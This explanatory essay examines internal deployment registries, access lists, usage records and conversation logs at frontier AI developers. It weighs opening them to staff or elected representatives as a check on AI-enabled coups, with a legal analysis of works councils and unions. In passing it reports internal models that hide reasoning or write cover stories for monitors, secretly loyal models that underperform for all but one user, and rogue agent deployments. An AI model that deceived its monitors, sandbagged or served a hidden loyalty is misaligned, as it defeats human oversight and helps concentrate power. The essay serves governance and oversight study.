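# Internal deployment registries and usage records open to staff at frontier AI developers

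## What a record of internal AI use contains

An internal deployment registry lists the AI models in use inside the company that developed them, along with each model's safeguards, who may use it and for what purposes. The idea applies to frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. A registry open to staff would let employees, or representatives they choose, look up which models their company is running and see records of who has used them. Nobody appears to have published a full plan for such a scheme. Its parts come from separate work on AI-enabled coups, the governance of internal deployment, reporting to regulators and labour law.

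Internal deployment, in the loosest sense, means making a model available for use inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Staff write code and run experiments with the model, often well before customers have access. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for roughly six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The wait seems shorter for newer models, though outsiders can rarely tell by how much. The guide's figure of three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5 covers only the time one outside tester had access.

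The best-dated case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems on its own. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the announcement, dates the start of internal use to 24 February, 42 days before the public heard about the model. Anthropic was worried that the model could damage the company's own systems, so it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It had not done this for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the use that followed in research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards, some of it without frequent human involvement.

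Some models may never be released. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest internal models. The story relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how many employees hold this view. The debate it describes is unsettled, but one option is to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is roughly the premise behind calls for better records of internal use.

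### Which models belong in the registry

Listing internally deployed models requires a definition of "internally deployed", and the literature has two different ones.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues reject "exclusively". They count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", even if the company also sells it. These tasks are work that materially shapes the developer's own AI research, development or infrastructure, and they list AI research, machine learning engineering,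 generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the core systems. They argue that most of what an outsider would want to know (how much autonomy the model has, what controls surround it, how far it automates research) matters just as much when customers can buy the same model. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for those that only the developer can reach.

The word "exclusively" can determine whether a registry lists a model, as Mythos Preview shows. In March 2026 the model met both definitions. Anthropic then gave partner organisations access for defensive cybersecurity, so on a literal reading the model was no longer "exclusively" available to its developer, although Anthropic's own staff could still use it. A registry built on that wording would have lost its most important entry just as outsiders learned that the model existed. Stix and colleagues probably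 do not intend this, since they mention early-access programmes and outside testers among the groups that might hold privileged access, but a company that wanted a short list could use the wording to justify leaving such models out.

The alternative has a different gap. If a chief executive's office used an unreleased model only to plan negotiations and lobbying, none of that work would be on the list of privileged tasks. Charnock and colleagues answer that a model available only to its developer is very likely to end up doing privileged work anyway. That seems right for most models, but it is less reassuring about a version that a handful of senior people keep to themselves, which is the version a worried employee would most want to find.

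Delaney and colleagues sit somewhere in between. They include every unreleased model, and add internal deployments of released models where these have enhanced capabilities, expanded access or reduced safety filters. The extreme case of reduced filters is a guardrail-free model, which the developer never trained to refuse harmful requests, or from which someone has removed that training. (Most of the literature calls such models "helpful-only".) Applied to five cases, the definitions give different registries:

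| Model in use inside the company | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that helps to train its successor | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Commercial model that staff use to write training code | Not listed | Listed | Only if the internal version is stronger, less filtered or has wider access |
| Guardrail-free copy of a commercial model, for safety tests | Listed | Listed | Listed |
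| Unreleased model that executives use only for business strategy | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Mythos Preview once partners had access | Not listed, on a literal reading | Listed | Listed |

A registry meant for staff has little reason to choose between them. It could list every unreleased model, every model that does privileged work and every version with weakened safeguards, though the list would be longer. Deciding what to treat as one entry is harder. Stix and colleagues note that some organisations seem to let staff train their own variants of a base model, and that these are difficult to track. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems change continuously, because developers don't have to settle on a version by a release date.

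### How internal use differs from public use

According to Kwon and Casper, companies use models without guardrails in research because they control the setting and know who their staff are, so they can accept weaker safeguards in return for better performance. Safety teams need such models because they can't properly test a model's knowledge of a pathogen if it refuses every question about it. Anthropic confirms that a version of Mythos Preview without any safeguards existed alongside the ordinary one during training. The same version would help anyone else who had access to it with almost anything, including harmful tasks. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is an early statement of this worry. It points out that testing a model before public release doesn't stop employees from misusing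 it before the tests take place.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls, still being built, to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than the company intends. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, without a person approving each step.) If employees can make this mistake, some presumably do not know which protections apply to the system they are using, and they could look this up in a registry entry.

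Permissions differ too. A customer normally reaches a model through a metered interface with limited rights. An internal user may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request, and the model itself may be able to read and change the company's private code and launch training runs. Stix and colleagues imagine an employee who uses the system prompt to instruct a model always to act in that employee's own interest. Writing in April 2025, they acknowledged that they had almost no public evidence of what developers actually allowed. Anthropic has since reported that one model, Mythos Preview, worked extensively as an autonomous agent and used computing resources in some applications. It had no permission to manage access controls, so it was not authorized to add users to its own access list.

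A record of internal use also needs to show who the users are. Stix and colleagues distinguish access for the whole company, for selected teams and for a few individuals such as the leadership, and they expect the least accountability where only a few have access. They also allow for a model whose only users are other AI systems, a possibility that no longer seems remote. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information they supplied about how they used and monitored AI. A record that can list only people as users would miss a good deal of the work.

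### Four layers of record

Records of internal AI use have four layers, each more detailed than the last. The distinction matters because someone could reasonably want to open one layer to all staff and restrict another.

The registry is the top layer. Each entry would list the model, its safeguards, its permitted categories of user and its permitted purposes, which the company would take from its internal usage policy, the written rules on who may use a model and for what. An employee could learn from the registry that a guardrail-free model exists, but not whether anybody uses it or keeps to the permitted purposes. The registry would also omit anything nobody entered. The extreme case is what METR calls a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started small ones. Even an honest inventory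 takes work to compile. Charnock and colleagues expect much of the cost of their own reporting scheme to come at the start, from building and reconciling a list of the models.

The next level down is the access list, which names the people, teams and AI agents that may use a given model. It should also state what kind of access each of them has. Delaney and colleagues separate ordinary queries from the right to train a model further and from access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since a person with the weights may be able to copy the model or remove its refusals. An access list would reveal exclusive access, where only one person or a small group can use the most powerful capabilities. But it records only permission, so it doesn't show whether the people listed have ever used the model or whether anyone else is using it through a colleague's account.

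The usage record includes who used the model, when, for what stated purpose and with how much computing power, but omits the text of the exchanges. It can reveal patterns that a list of permitted users cannot, such as a sudden burst of activity at night or steady growth in one team's use. The stated purpose may be unreliable because the user supplies it. If an agent starts a job, the record needs the name of the person who started the agent, otherwise the job can be traced only to a piece of software.

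The last layer is the conversation log, the stored text of what a user asked and what the model answered or did. It is the only layer that could show a reader that a "safety test" was really a request for help with something else. It is also the layer most likely to contain private remarks, trade secrets and working attack code, so the case for opening it widely is much weaker than for the other layers. Even a complete log does not show what the user did with an answer afterwards. The model's own account of its reasoning may also be misleading. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitors. The volume of text is another obstacle where agents work around the clock, and developers already rely on automated monitoring. Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most", but not all, other internal use of frontier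 agents.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, but the arithmetic shows why the middle layers need each other. A developer keeps a guardrail-free model for safety and security testing. Fourteen people may use it: eight safety testers, four security engineers and two people in the chief executive's office. Usage is counted in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being an hour's work by one of the processors that run AI models. Over one month the figures are these:

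| Group | Permitted users | Share of users | GPU-hours | Share of use | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testers | 8 | 57% | 300 | 50% | 37.5 |
| Security engineers | 4 | 29% | 60 | 10% | 15 |
| Chief executive's office | 2 | 14% | 240 | 40% | 120 |
| Total | 14 | 100% | 600 | 100% | 43 |

The registry lists a model without guardrails and gives a sensible purpose for it. Twelve of the fourteen people on the access list are testers. The other two are from the chief executive's office, and their access could be explained by senior staff wanting to see what the company has built. Only the usage record shows that these two people account for 240 of the 600 hours, or 40 per cent, and that each uses the model more than three times as much as the average safety tester. The conversation log would contain what they asked, but reading a few exchanges would not reveal their share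 of computing time.

The 40 per cent figure proves nothing by itself, because one long automated job can use more processor time than weeks of short questions, and the two may have been preparing a demonstration for the board. But a colleague who sees the figure has a reason to ask about it and the names of the people to ask.

Whether the usage record shows the pattern also depends on how finely the company breaks down the numbers. A monthly total alone would hide it. Existing disclosure proposals mostly ask for about that level of detail. Charnock and colleagues would have developers state roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are, and what proportion of internal computing goes to internally deployed models. Delaney and colleagues ask for the number of people at each level of access, the number who can use versions with reduced safety filters, and whether the company logs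 all interactions. The invented developer could answer all these questions accurately without revealing the 40 per cent. Delaney and colleagues also ask about automated searches for unusual patterns. Such a search would be the most likely way to find it, provided that whoever received the alert was free to act on it when it concerned the chief executive's office.

The effect of the records depends heavily on who can read which layer. One option is to open them to all employees. The theory is that a small group hoping to turn exclusive access into political power would then have to hide it from hundreds of colleagues. Another is to let staff representatives, such as union officers or elected works council members, inspect the records on everyone's behalf and keep sensitive details confidential. Stix and colleagues propose an internal oversight board to supervise use, with tiered access for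 authorised users, and the records could be restricted to those people. Delaney and colleagues would send the sensitive details to regulators, and Charnock and colleagues would also give independent evaluators access.

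## The case for showing the records to many employees

The case for showing these records to many employees comes mostly from research on coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They consider systems that beat the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and accept that AI was much weaker when they wrote. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the risk of such a coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up".

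The report has only a few lines on employees' access to information. Most of its recommendations concern the rules that models follow, security, and contracts with governments. But its theory of how being watched might stop somebody from seizing power is the main reason to open a registry to hundreds of people rather than to a small committee.

### Why executives are the insiders to worry about

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and an attempt to seize power can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways advanced AI could remove that obstacle.

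An AI workforce might be openly loyal to whoever runs the institution. This is called singular loyalty, and it needn't start with bad intentions. In one scenario, a developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues successfully that these would slow the work. The company then has a workforce that will do unethical things as long as they are lawful.

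A secret loyalty is harder to spot because the model appears to serve the institution while working for one person. If it helps build the next model, it can pass the loyalty on, and a later model might eventually control weapons.

A person with exclusive access to an AI that is superhuman at strategy or hacking has an advantage over everyone else from the start, even if no army or ministry has adopted AI.

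A chief executive with sole access to the best research models could use them to plant secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. A secretly loyal model could also do mediocre work for everyone except the person it is loyal to, so an access list might show a thousand names when only one of those people can use the model's full capability.

Discussions of insider threats tend to focus on people other than senior executives. Delaney and colleagues, for instance, mention personal grievances, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for foreign powers. Davidson and colleagues consider senior executives the most serious insiders, because they can ask for what a spy would have to steal. A company may have good reasons to keep a dangerous model from most of its staff. Its chief executive could then claim an exemption for the sake of productivity and ask not to be monitored, citing legal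 liability. Davidson and colleagues doubt that employees could block such a demand even if they wanted to. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on employees, and it suggests that records are useful less for helping staff block the demand themselves than for helping them warn people who can.

Senior people also influence who gets computing power, which can matter as much as access. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 went from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent on a mathematics competition test when it had more computing power to use while answering. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the computers used to train a future model might be able to run hundreds of millions of copies of it, each at least as good as a top human expert. If a leader diverted 1 per cent of that capacity to plotting, the effort would equal that of a million or more very able people,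 but the company's total usage would barely change.

### What staff would see

Davidson and colleagues want developers to be open about five things: what their models can do, how people use them, the written rules for the models' behaviour, the safeguards against coups, and the company's own assessment of the risk. On use, they want developers to disclose "who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute", which is very close to a usage record. They think this openness matters most in military work and in AI research, where a hidden change could spread to later models.

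Ideally, they would make all of this information public. Where publication would threaten national security, enable misuse or give away intellectual property, they would share it with several trusted groups. The first is "a significant number of employees at the AI project", followed by officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. They would add academics, allied countries, civil society and journalists where possible. The auditors would have enough access to check that the information is accurate and the redactions are fair.

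An appendix goes further and covers conversation logs. It deals with general-purpose skills such as political strategy, which the authors would like developers to share with the public or at least with trusted groups. If a developer shares such a skill with neither, they want trusted groups to be able to monitor any use of it through logs and transcripts. Their examples of trusted groups again include a large number of employees, though the wording would also let a company choose the other groups instead.

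The proposal doesn't specify how many employees count as a significant number, which anyone implementing it would need to know. Davidson spoke to 80,000 Hours of giving 100 employees access to the best strategy capabilities, but that number was only an example, and it concerned using the models rather than seeing the records. A footnote comes closer to a principle, suggesting that oversight of military research should ideally involve enough people that whistleblowers "would reliably notice and alert outsiders".

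The authors don't say who would pick the employees either. They ask for legislators from every major party, so they see the danger of a one-sided audience, but they set no similar condition for staff, and an executive could fill the list with friends. They also don't specify what form the record would take, how often the company would update it or how much detail each entry would include.

They also give employees no right to inspect anything. Another footnote urges government officials to actively request information and to mandate its release where necessary, but employees get no equivalent. Davidson told AXRP that the recommendations were high-level and that "exactly how we're going to structure this transparency requirement" still needed work. He did encourage employees to seek positive confirmation that nobody is building in hidden loyalties, and to decide in advance what would make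 them blow the whistle. That would be a good habit, but if employees have no right to an answer, a company could decline to give one. Forethought does report that it advises staff at frontier AI companies on reducing some of the risks it has highlighted.

### How visibility could stop a power grab

One of the report's scenarios shows what a reader of the records might notice. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development under one authority and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and on its advice he orders his AI workforce to hide a loyalty to him in every future system. The military adopts these systems, and combat robots eventually surround the White House.

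Suppose several hundred staff had been able to read the access lists and usage records. Early on, they would have seen human names replaced by agents that all traced back to one man. Later, they would have seen an adviser with a single user. The order to insert secret loyalties would have been much harder to spot, because it would have looked like ordinary training work. So the records would have been most informative during the preparations, when Reeves had perhaps done nothing illegal and people could still object.

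An employee who notices something like this can ask about it, tell the board or go to an outsider. Davidson and colleagues want secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation for those who do. They also want developers to configure models to alert independent parties if anyone asks for help with a coup.

Davidson told AXRP that, when it comes to coups, he worries more about "legitimate" deployments than rogue ones, and that he would monitor how everyone uses large amounts of computing power. A registry could help with this, since an executive's approved project should appear in it.

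A rough calculation with an illustrative figure shows why the number of readers matters. If each person who can see the record has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a suspicious pattern and speaking up, and they act independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 18 per cent with 10 readers and 87 per cent with 100. Real colleagues don't act independently, since they talk to each other, share loyalties and may each wait for somebody else to go first. They also may not read the records at all. Still, the preference for many readers over a few must rest on something like this arithmetic.

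Davidson thinks the more likely danger is a leader who has no plot to detect but keeps taking whatever next step brings a little more power. The report describes a leader who considers a coup only after a superintelligent model without guardrails points out that seizing power would best serve the leader's aims, and supplies a plan with plausible deniability. Without casual access to such a model, that leader wouldn't have the conversation. Davidson and his coauthors think obstacles of this kind might prevent most coup attempts, even if a determined person could get past them.

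A record that colleagues can read would be a modest obstacle of the same kind. A chief executive who wanted a private copy of a model without guardrails would have to either accept an entry that hundreds of employees could see or ask for an exemption and give a reason. Many people in that position would drop the idea, especially if they only half wanted it.

The evidence for deterrence is thin. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 study which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. But doing one's job better is different from giving up a chance at political power, and most employees, unlike company leaders, can't dismiss the auditor. The argument depends on a guess that the people who might one day run these companies include many more opportunists than committed plotters. That seems plausible, but nobody has the data to test it.

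Closing the record could also alert staff to a problem. Once they are used to looking up who uses a model, a leader who closes the record has to explain why, and even people who have never thought about coups notice the loss. Davidson and colleagues argue that removing transparency would hurt other powerful actors, who could resist. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested making internal controls so normal that scrapping them would be conspicuous, and Davidson agreed. The argument about resistance applies to employees only if they count as powerful actors. A government customer can cancel a contract, while an engineer can complain, stop work or resign, which hurts the company only as long as it needs engineers.

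### Why the timing matters

Hundreds of people now help to develop a model such as GPT-5, Davidson told 80,000 Hours, and anyone who tampered with it would risk one of them noticing and reporting it. Once AI can do the research, executives can replace these people. Employees then can't resist by withholding their labour, and they no longer see day to day how the company builds its models. Researchers also have access to frontier models because their jobs require it, so if the jobs go, the access list can shrink to a few leaders without anyone deciding to exclude the rest. Hadshar described a similar course of events in a later interview with Qureshi for the same podcast, with large layoffs, AI systems loyal to a small group at the top, and perhaps power struggles inside the company.

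These are reasons to start early. Davidson and colleagues want their safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup, and said in April 2025 that preparation should begin immediately. Wiblin said controls should arrive while a company still has thousands of researchers, not when five people are left. According to Kwon and Casper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which is about fifteen months away as of December 2026. OpenAI may miss that goal, and a company that can automate research doesn't have to dismiss its researchers. Davidson and colleagues want employees to keep their influence even when AI could replace them, with different human teams in charge of different stages of development.

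Employees have the most leverage while the danger seems remote, but that is also when they have the least reason to use it to push for a registry. Davidson's advice on language may help. He told the AXRP podcast that talk of coups can sound extreme and accusatory, and that "system integrity" or "checks and balances" works better in many settings. He has also pointed out that controls on internal use help against foreign spies, so employees can support them without suspecting their own chief executive.

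An early registry would also need to plan for the company getting smaller. Opening the records to all employees is a strong safeguard at a company of three thousand people, but it would be nearly worthless if the staff shrank to five. The rule could set a minimum number of human readers, or give outsiders the right to read the records when staff numbers fall below that minimum. The other recipients on the report's list, such as legislators and auditors, would provide some of this protection.

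### If a leader removes the record

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They reply that some safeguards, such as government oversight and technically enforced contract terms, are outside the leader's control, and that a coalition of other people might defend the rest. They add that it is hard to justify scrapping a safeguard that takes up little of researchers' time, and that opportunists may never try.

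Some of these replies fit an employee registry better than others. If the registry draws on existing access controls, it should take few resources to run, so a leader couldn't easily blame it for slow progress. But it would probably begin as company policy, and according to the paper, internal policies are easier to establish than laws and easier to remove.

Wiblin suggested to Davidson that the only companies to adopt such controls might be those that were never going to do anything bad. Davidson was more optimistic. He argued that when a company first introduces the controls, its leaders have no plot to protect and the controls look like a sensible way to prevent misuse by anybody, so exempting senior people would be hard to justify. He also thought the controls might later become legal requirements if enough companies adopted and formalised them.

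That argument explains how a registry might start more convincingly than how it would survive. Davidson also told AXRP that chief executives of AI companies face few effective checks in practice, and that they will quite likely want to increase their own power at the margin. A leader in that position could avoid scrutiny without abolishing the record, by exempting the executive office or a broad category called "confidential strategy". Staff would notice only if the record had to list its own exemptions.

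The leader could also lie. Davidson's answer to this was about the published rules for models' behaviour, but it also applies here. An early lie would be very damaging to the leader if somebody discovered it, so a person who merely wants more power might choose another route. That damage depends on outsiders being able to check. For models, Davidson has suggested that developers deposit a copy of the weights in a secure place outside their control, so that they can't destroy evidence of a secret loyalty. The same could work for old usage records. Staff could still lose access to the record, but the deposited copy would preserve whatever the leader wanted to hide.

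Delaney and colleagues, who would keep sensitive details for regulators, warn that a malicious insider could exploit detailed information about a company's defences. This is a good argument against showing every engineer how those defences work, but a much weaker one when the insider is a chief executive, who can probably find out already. A company could also show staff who uses which model while withholding its detection methods.

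### Loyal colleagues and false purposes

Employees might see everything and approve. Davidson and colleagues note that a person may seize power because they believe the alternative is a global catastrophe, and their coworkers could share that belief. Davidson and colleagues don't directly address loyal staff, but they warn a coup leader's supporters that AI would let the leader replace everyone afterwards, including the closest allies. They also argue that people who don't know who will end up in charge, even powerful people, have an interest in making sure that nobody can take over. Both points give a loyal employee reason to worry, but only if the employee thinks that far ahead and distrusts someone they admire.

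Loyalty weakens the scheme but does not necessarily defeat it. In the earlier calculation, if half of the 100 readers would never speak up, the chance that somebody does falls from 87 to 64 per cent. If the leader picks the readers, it could fall to zero. The lack of a rule on who selects the readers is therefore a more serious gap than the lack of a required number of readers, and is one reason to consider elected representatives.

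Another argument for a widely shared record comes from how coups succeed. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explained on the AXRP podcast that a minority of soldiers can win because the majority don't know that most of their comrades object, so each stays quiet for fear of being alone. Employees who suspect their leadership may be in a similar position. If everyone can see the same entry, and knows that the others can see it too, raising it with a colleague is less risky than passing on a rumour.

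Falsely stated purposes are harder to deal with. "Research on detecting secret loyalties" would be an excellent cover, because people who do that research legitimately may need to build models with secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that some coup-related misuse is hard to separate from legal activities such as lobbying. As a partial solution, they propose allowing ambiguous work, logging it, and having reviewers later compare it with the person's official duties. Projects that need a lot of computing power would require approval from more people and closer review. Finnveden has suggested using AI to search many conversations over long periods, since a careful person could split a bad request into harmless-looking pieces. However, reviewing logs afterwards helps much less if a single bad answer is enough to cause harm.

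Comparing each person's AI use with their job duties should work well for most staff. If a recruiter spends thousands of GPU-hours on hacking research, colleagues can easily see the mismatch. A chief executive's duties cover strategy, security, research and relations with government, so almost any stated purpose fits. The amount of computing power is harder to fake than the purpose, but a colleague who sees a very large number next to "strategic planning" still can't tell what is being planned.

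## The case for inspection by elected representatives

In this version of the scheme, employees elect a few people to read the access lists and usage records for everyone, question managers about odd entries and keep the sensitive details to themselves. An engineer who sees a very large number next to "strategic planning" can't make anyone explain it, but a representative with the votes of several hundred engineers might be able to. Electing representatives also makes specific people responsible for reading the records, and it prevents an executive from giving that job to friends.

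Most people who have called for elected representatives at AI companies had other issues in mind, such as military contracts, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to deployment registries and usage records.

### Scarce researchers and a seat on the board

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers have more power over the technology than people assume because companies find them hard to replace. It cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though it accepts that the number has since grown. It suggests that these employees could push for an elected representative on the company's board, or for a works council, a body of elected employees that would advise executives.

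A director elected by staff would have much more access to records of model use than an advisory council would. Delaware company law, which governs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role. A staff-elected director would therefore have a good claim to see who had been using a model without guardrails. A purely advisory council would see only what executives chose to show it. But the director would have only one vote, and whoever controls the board now would have to give up a seat.

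One of the commentary's examples, evidently OpenAI in 2023, is awkward. Employees threatened to leave en masse after their board fired the chief executive, and they got him back. They certainly had leverage, but they used it to restore a leader whom the board, which was supposed to check him, had just removed. Staff who feel that strongly about a leader could easily elect representatives who feel the same.

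Researchers' leverage may not last either. The commentary predicts that their power will grow with the technology, but Davidson and colleagues expect that power to collapse once AI can do the research. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that staff at Google DeepMind want a union now, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too.

### Trust and governance at Google DeepMind

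Andreas Kirsch argued in a June 2026 essay that trust is no substitute for governance at Google DeepMind. He was a senior research scientist there in April, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quoted him saying he was "speechless" at the news.

Turner, a research scientist who resigned over Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal, recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* how chief executive Demis Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way. Hassabis decided instead to build trust with Google and take part in discussions when safety questions came up. Turner allows that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, but points out that the deal made no binding concession to the employees who had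 objected. He concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve.

Turner's account shows how little a well-placed employee may know, although he doesn't ask for inspection by elected representatives. He had written a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight and sent it to Hassabis, yet he learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that Google had signed the deal. Google never announced it internally.

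One DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that colleagues were questioning whether the military would use their systems in ways they "cannot see or verify". A registry of internal deployments would not tell them, because the Pentagon is a customer. They would need a record of customers' use, which the company may not have for classified networks. Elected representatives with a general right to ask how the company's models are used, inside and outside the company, would be in a better position to find out than staff who can only read an internal registry.

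### The union drive in London

DeepMind's London staff are trying to get their own representatives. The campaign began after February 2025, when Alphabet dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that the union's members at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent in May 2026 to seek recognition, which would require management to negotiate with the union. Fortune (2026) noted that there had been no vote among DeepMind's employees in general.

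Management declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. The union felt the talks went badly. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that resolves disputes between employers and unions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, the unions want the committee to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. The company would have to respect the ballot's result.

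Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. Steinhorn gives 1,200 but also uses that number for the whole London office, which may explain the difference. On 1 December Steinhorn expected the vote "soon", though nobody had announced a date. The union would need a simple majority of those voting to win. Another union, Prospect, is also recruiting. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Google will let Prospect into its UK offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

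The organisers want Google to commit to not developing weapons and to refuse contracts that harm people or enable surveillance. They also want an independent ethics oversight body and a right for employees to refuse projects on moral grounds. AI Directory also lists a demand for a say over AI that affects their jobs. An anonymous employee, writing for ZNetwork, mentions assurances about redundancies due to automation and says the union will seek to negotiate over "how our work is used".

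None of these demands is for a registry, an access list or usage records. The closest is the hope of negotiating over how the work is used. Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* quotes John Chadfield, a national officer of the Communication Workers Union, who describes an equally broad aim of holding Google to its own ethical standards, including on "what the products do, and who they work with". The campaign's complaints are mainly about what governments do with the models. The proposed ethics body could inspect internal use if its powers included that.

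Employees at other companies may have concerns closer to the worry about exclusive access. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some staff at Anthropic are becoming more open to organising, partly because of governance issues that would centralise power. This is weak evidence, since it is one person's impression of another company, but it is the only sign here that fear of concentrated power might motivate a union.

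### What the law would let representatives see

The registry entry on the guardrail-free model with 14 permitted users contains no names or hours of use. Whether representatives would get the entry if they asked for it depends mostly on the country.

The request would have its best chance in Germany. Section 80 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to give an elected works council full and timely information for its duties, and to hand over the documents it needs on request. Those duties include checking that the employer obeys the laws and agreements that protect employees. Section 90 also requires the employer to inform the council, with documents, about planned working methods, early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan. Since 2021, this has expressly included the use of AI.

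The safety testers and security engineers use the model in their daily work, so introducing it changes how they work, and the council could probably obtain most of the registry entry on that basis. The usage record would be harder to obtain because the Act largely excludes senior executives from the workforce that a council represents. If the two users in the chief executive's office are executives, the council would need to connect their hours to the protection of ordinary employees. Its listed duties do not include preventing a coup. The council might well learn that the model exists without learning that the chief executive's office accounts for 40 per cent of its use.

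A works council could at least get expert help in understanding what it received. It normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, but under section 80 an expert counts as necessary when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer must still agree on the person and the fee. The council also has a say over technology that can monitor employees, which could give it some influence over the design of the usage record.

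All of this applies to workplaces in Germany. A council at an American developer's Munich office could ask about the models its own colleagues use, but it would struggle to get records of what executives do in San Francisco.

EU Directive 2002/14 sets minimum requirements for informing and consulting employees. Each member state applies it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Employers must tell employee representatives how the business is likely to develop. They must also inform and consult them about threats to jobs and about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised.

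Deploying one more model to 14 people would rarely be a substantial change, so the request would probably fail. It would be stronger if management planned to hand most of its engineering to internal agents, since representatives could argue that they can't assess the plan without knowing which agents it involves. Even then, the directive lets countries allow an employer to withhold information if disclosing it would, by objective criteria, seriously harm the business. A company would surely try to withhold information about a model with no safeguards on these grounds, and the representatives would have to challenge the refusal before a court or another public body.

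Britain kept its own version of the EU's rules on informing and consulting employees after it left the EU. Two per cent of employees, with a minimum of 15 people, can request information and consultation arrangements. In a company of 1,200, that means 24 people, far fewer than it takes to win a union ballot. But the default arrangements cover much the same subjects as the EU directive, so employees probably still couldn't see the registry entry.

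A recognised union has a separate right to information under section 181 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. The employer must disclose information if the union's bargaining would suffer materially without it and good industrial relations practice favours disclosure. The right covers only the subjects on which the employer recognises the union. For a union that wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee, those subjects are pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree on more. A request for the registry entry would almost certainly fail.

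DeepMind's management has noticed this. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a DeepMind spokesperson describing the original request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", and employees told Steinhorn that the company now argues they can't negotiate over contracts and technologies. The company appears to be right about the legal default, so the union would need a voluntary agreement to negotiate over those subjects. If an agreement covered the right to refuse projects, for instance, the union could argue that it needs to know what the projects are to negotiate that right.

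Even under a broad agreement, section 182 would let an employer refuse to show a union original documents. The employer could also withhold information about a particular individual who hasn't consented to its disclosure, or information whose disclosure would substantially injure the business. The union might obtain a summary of the registry entry, but it would be very unlikely to see the access list, which is mostly names.

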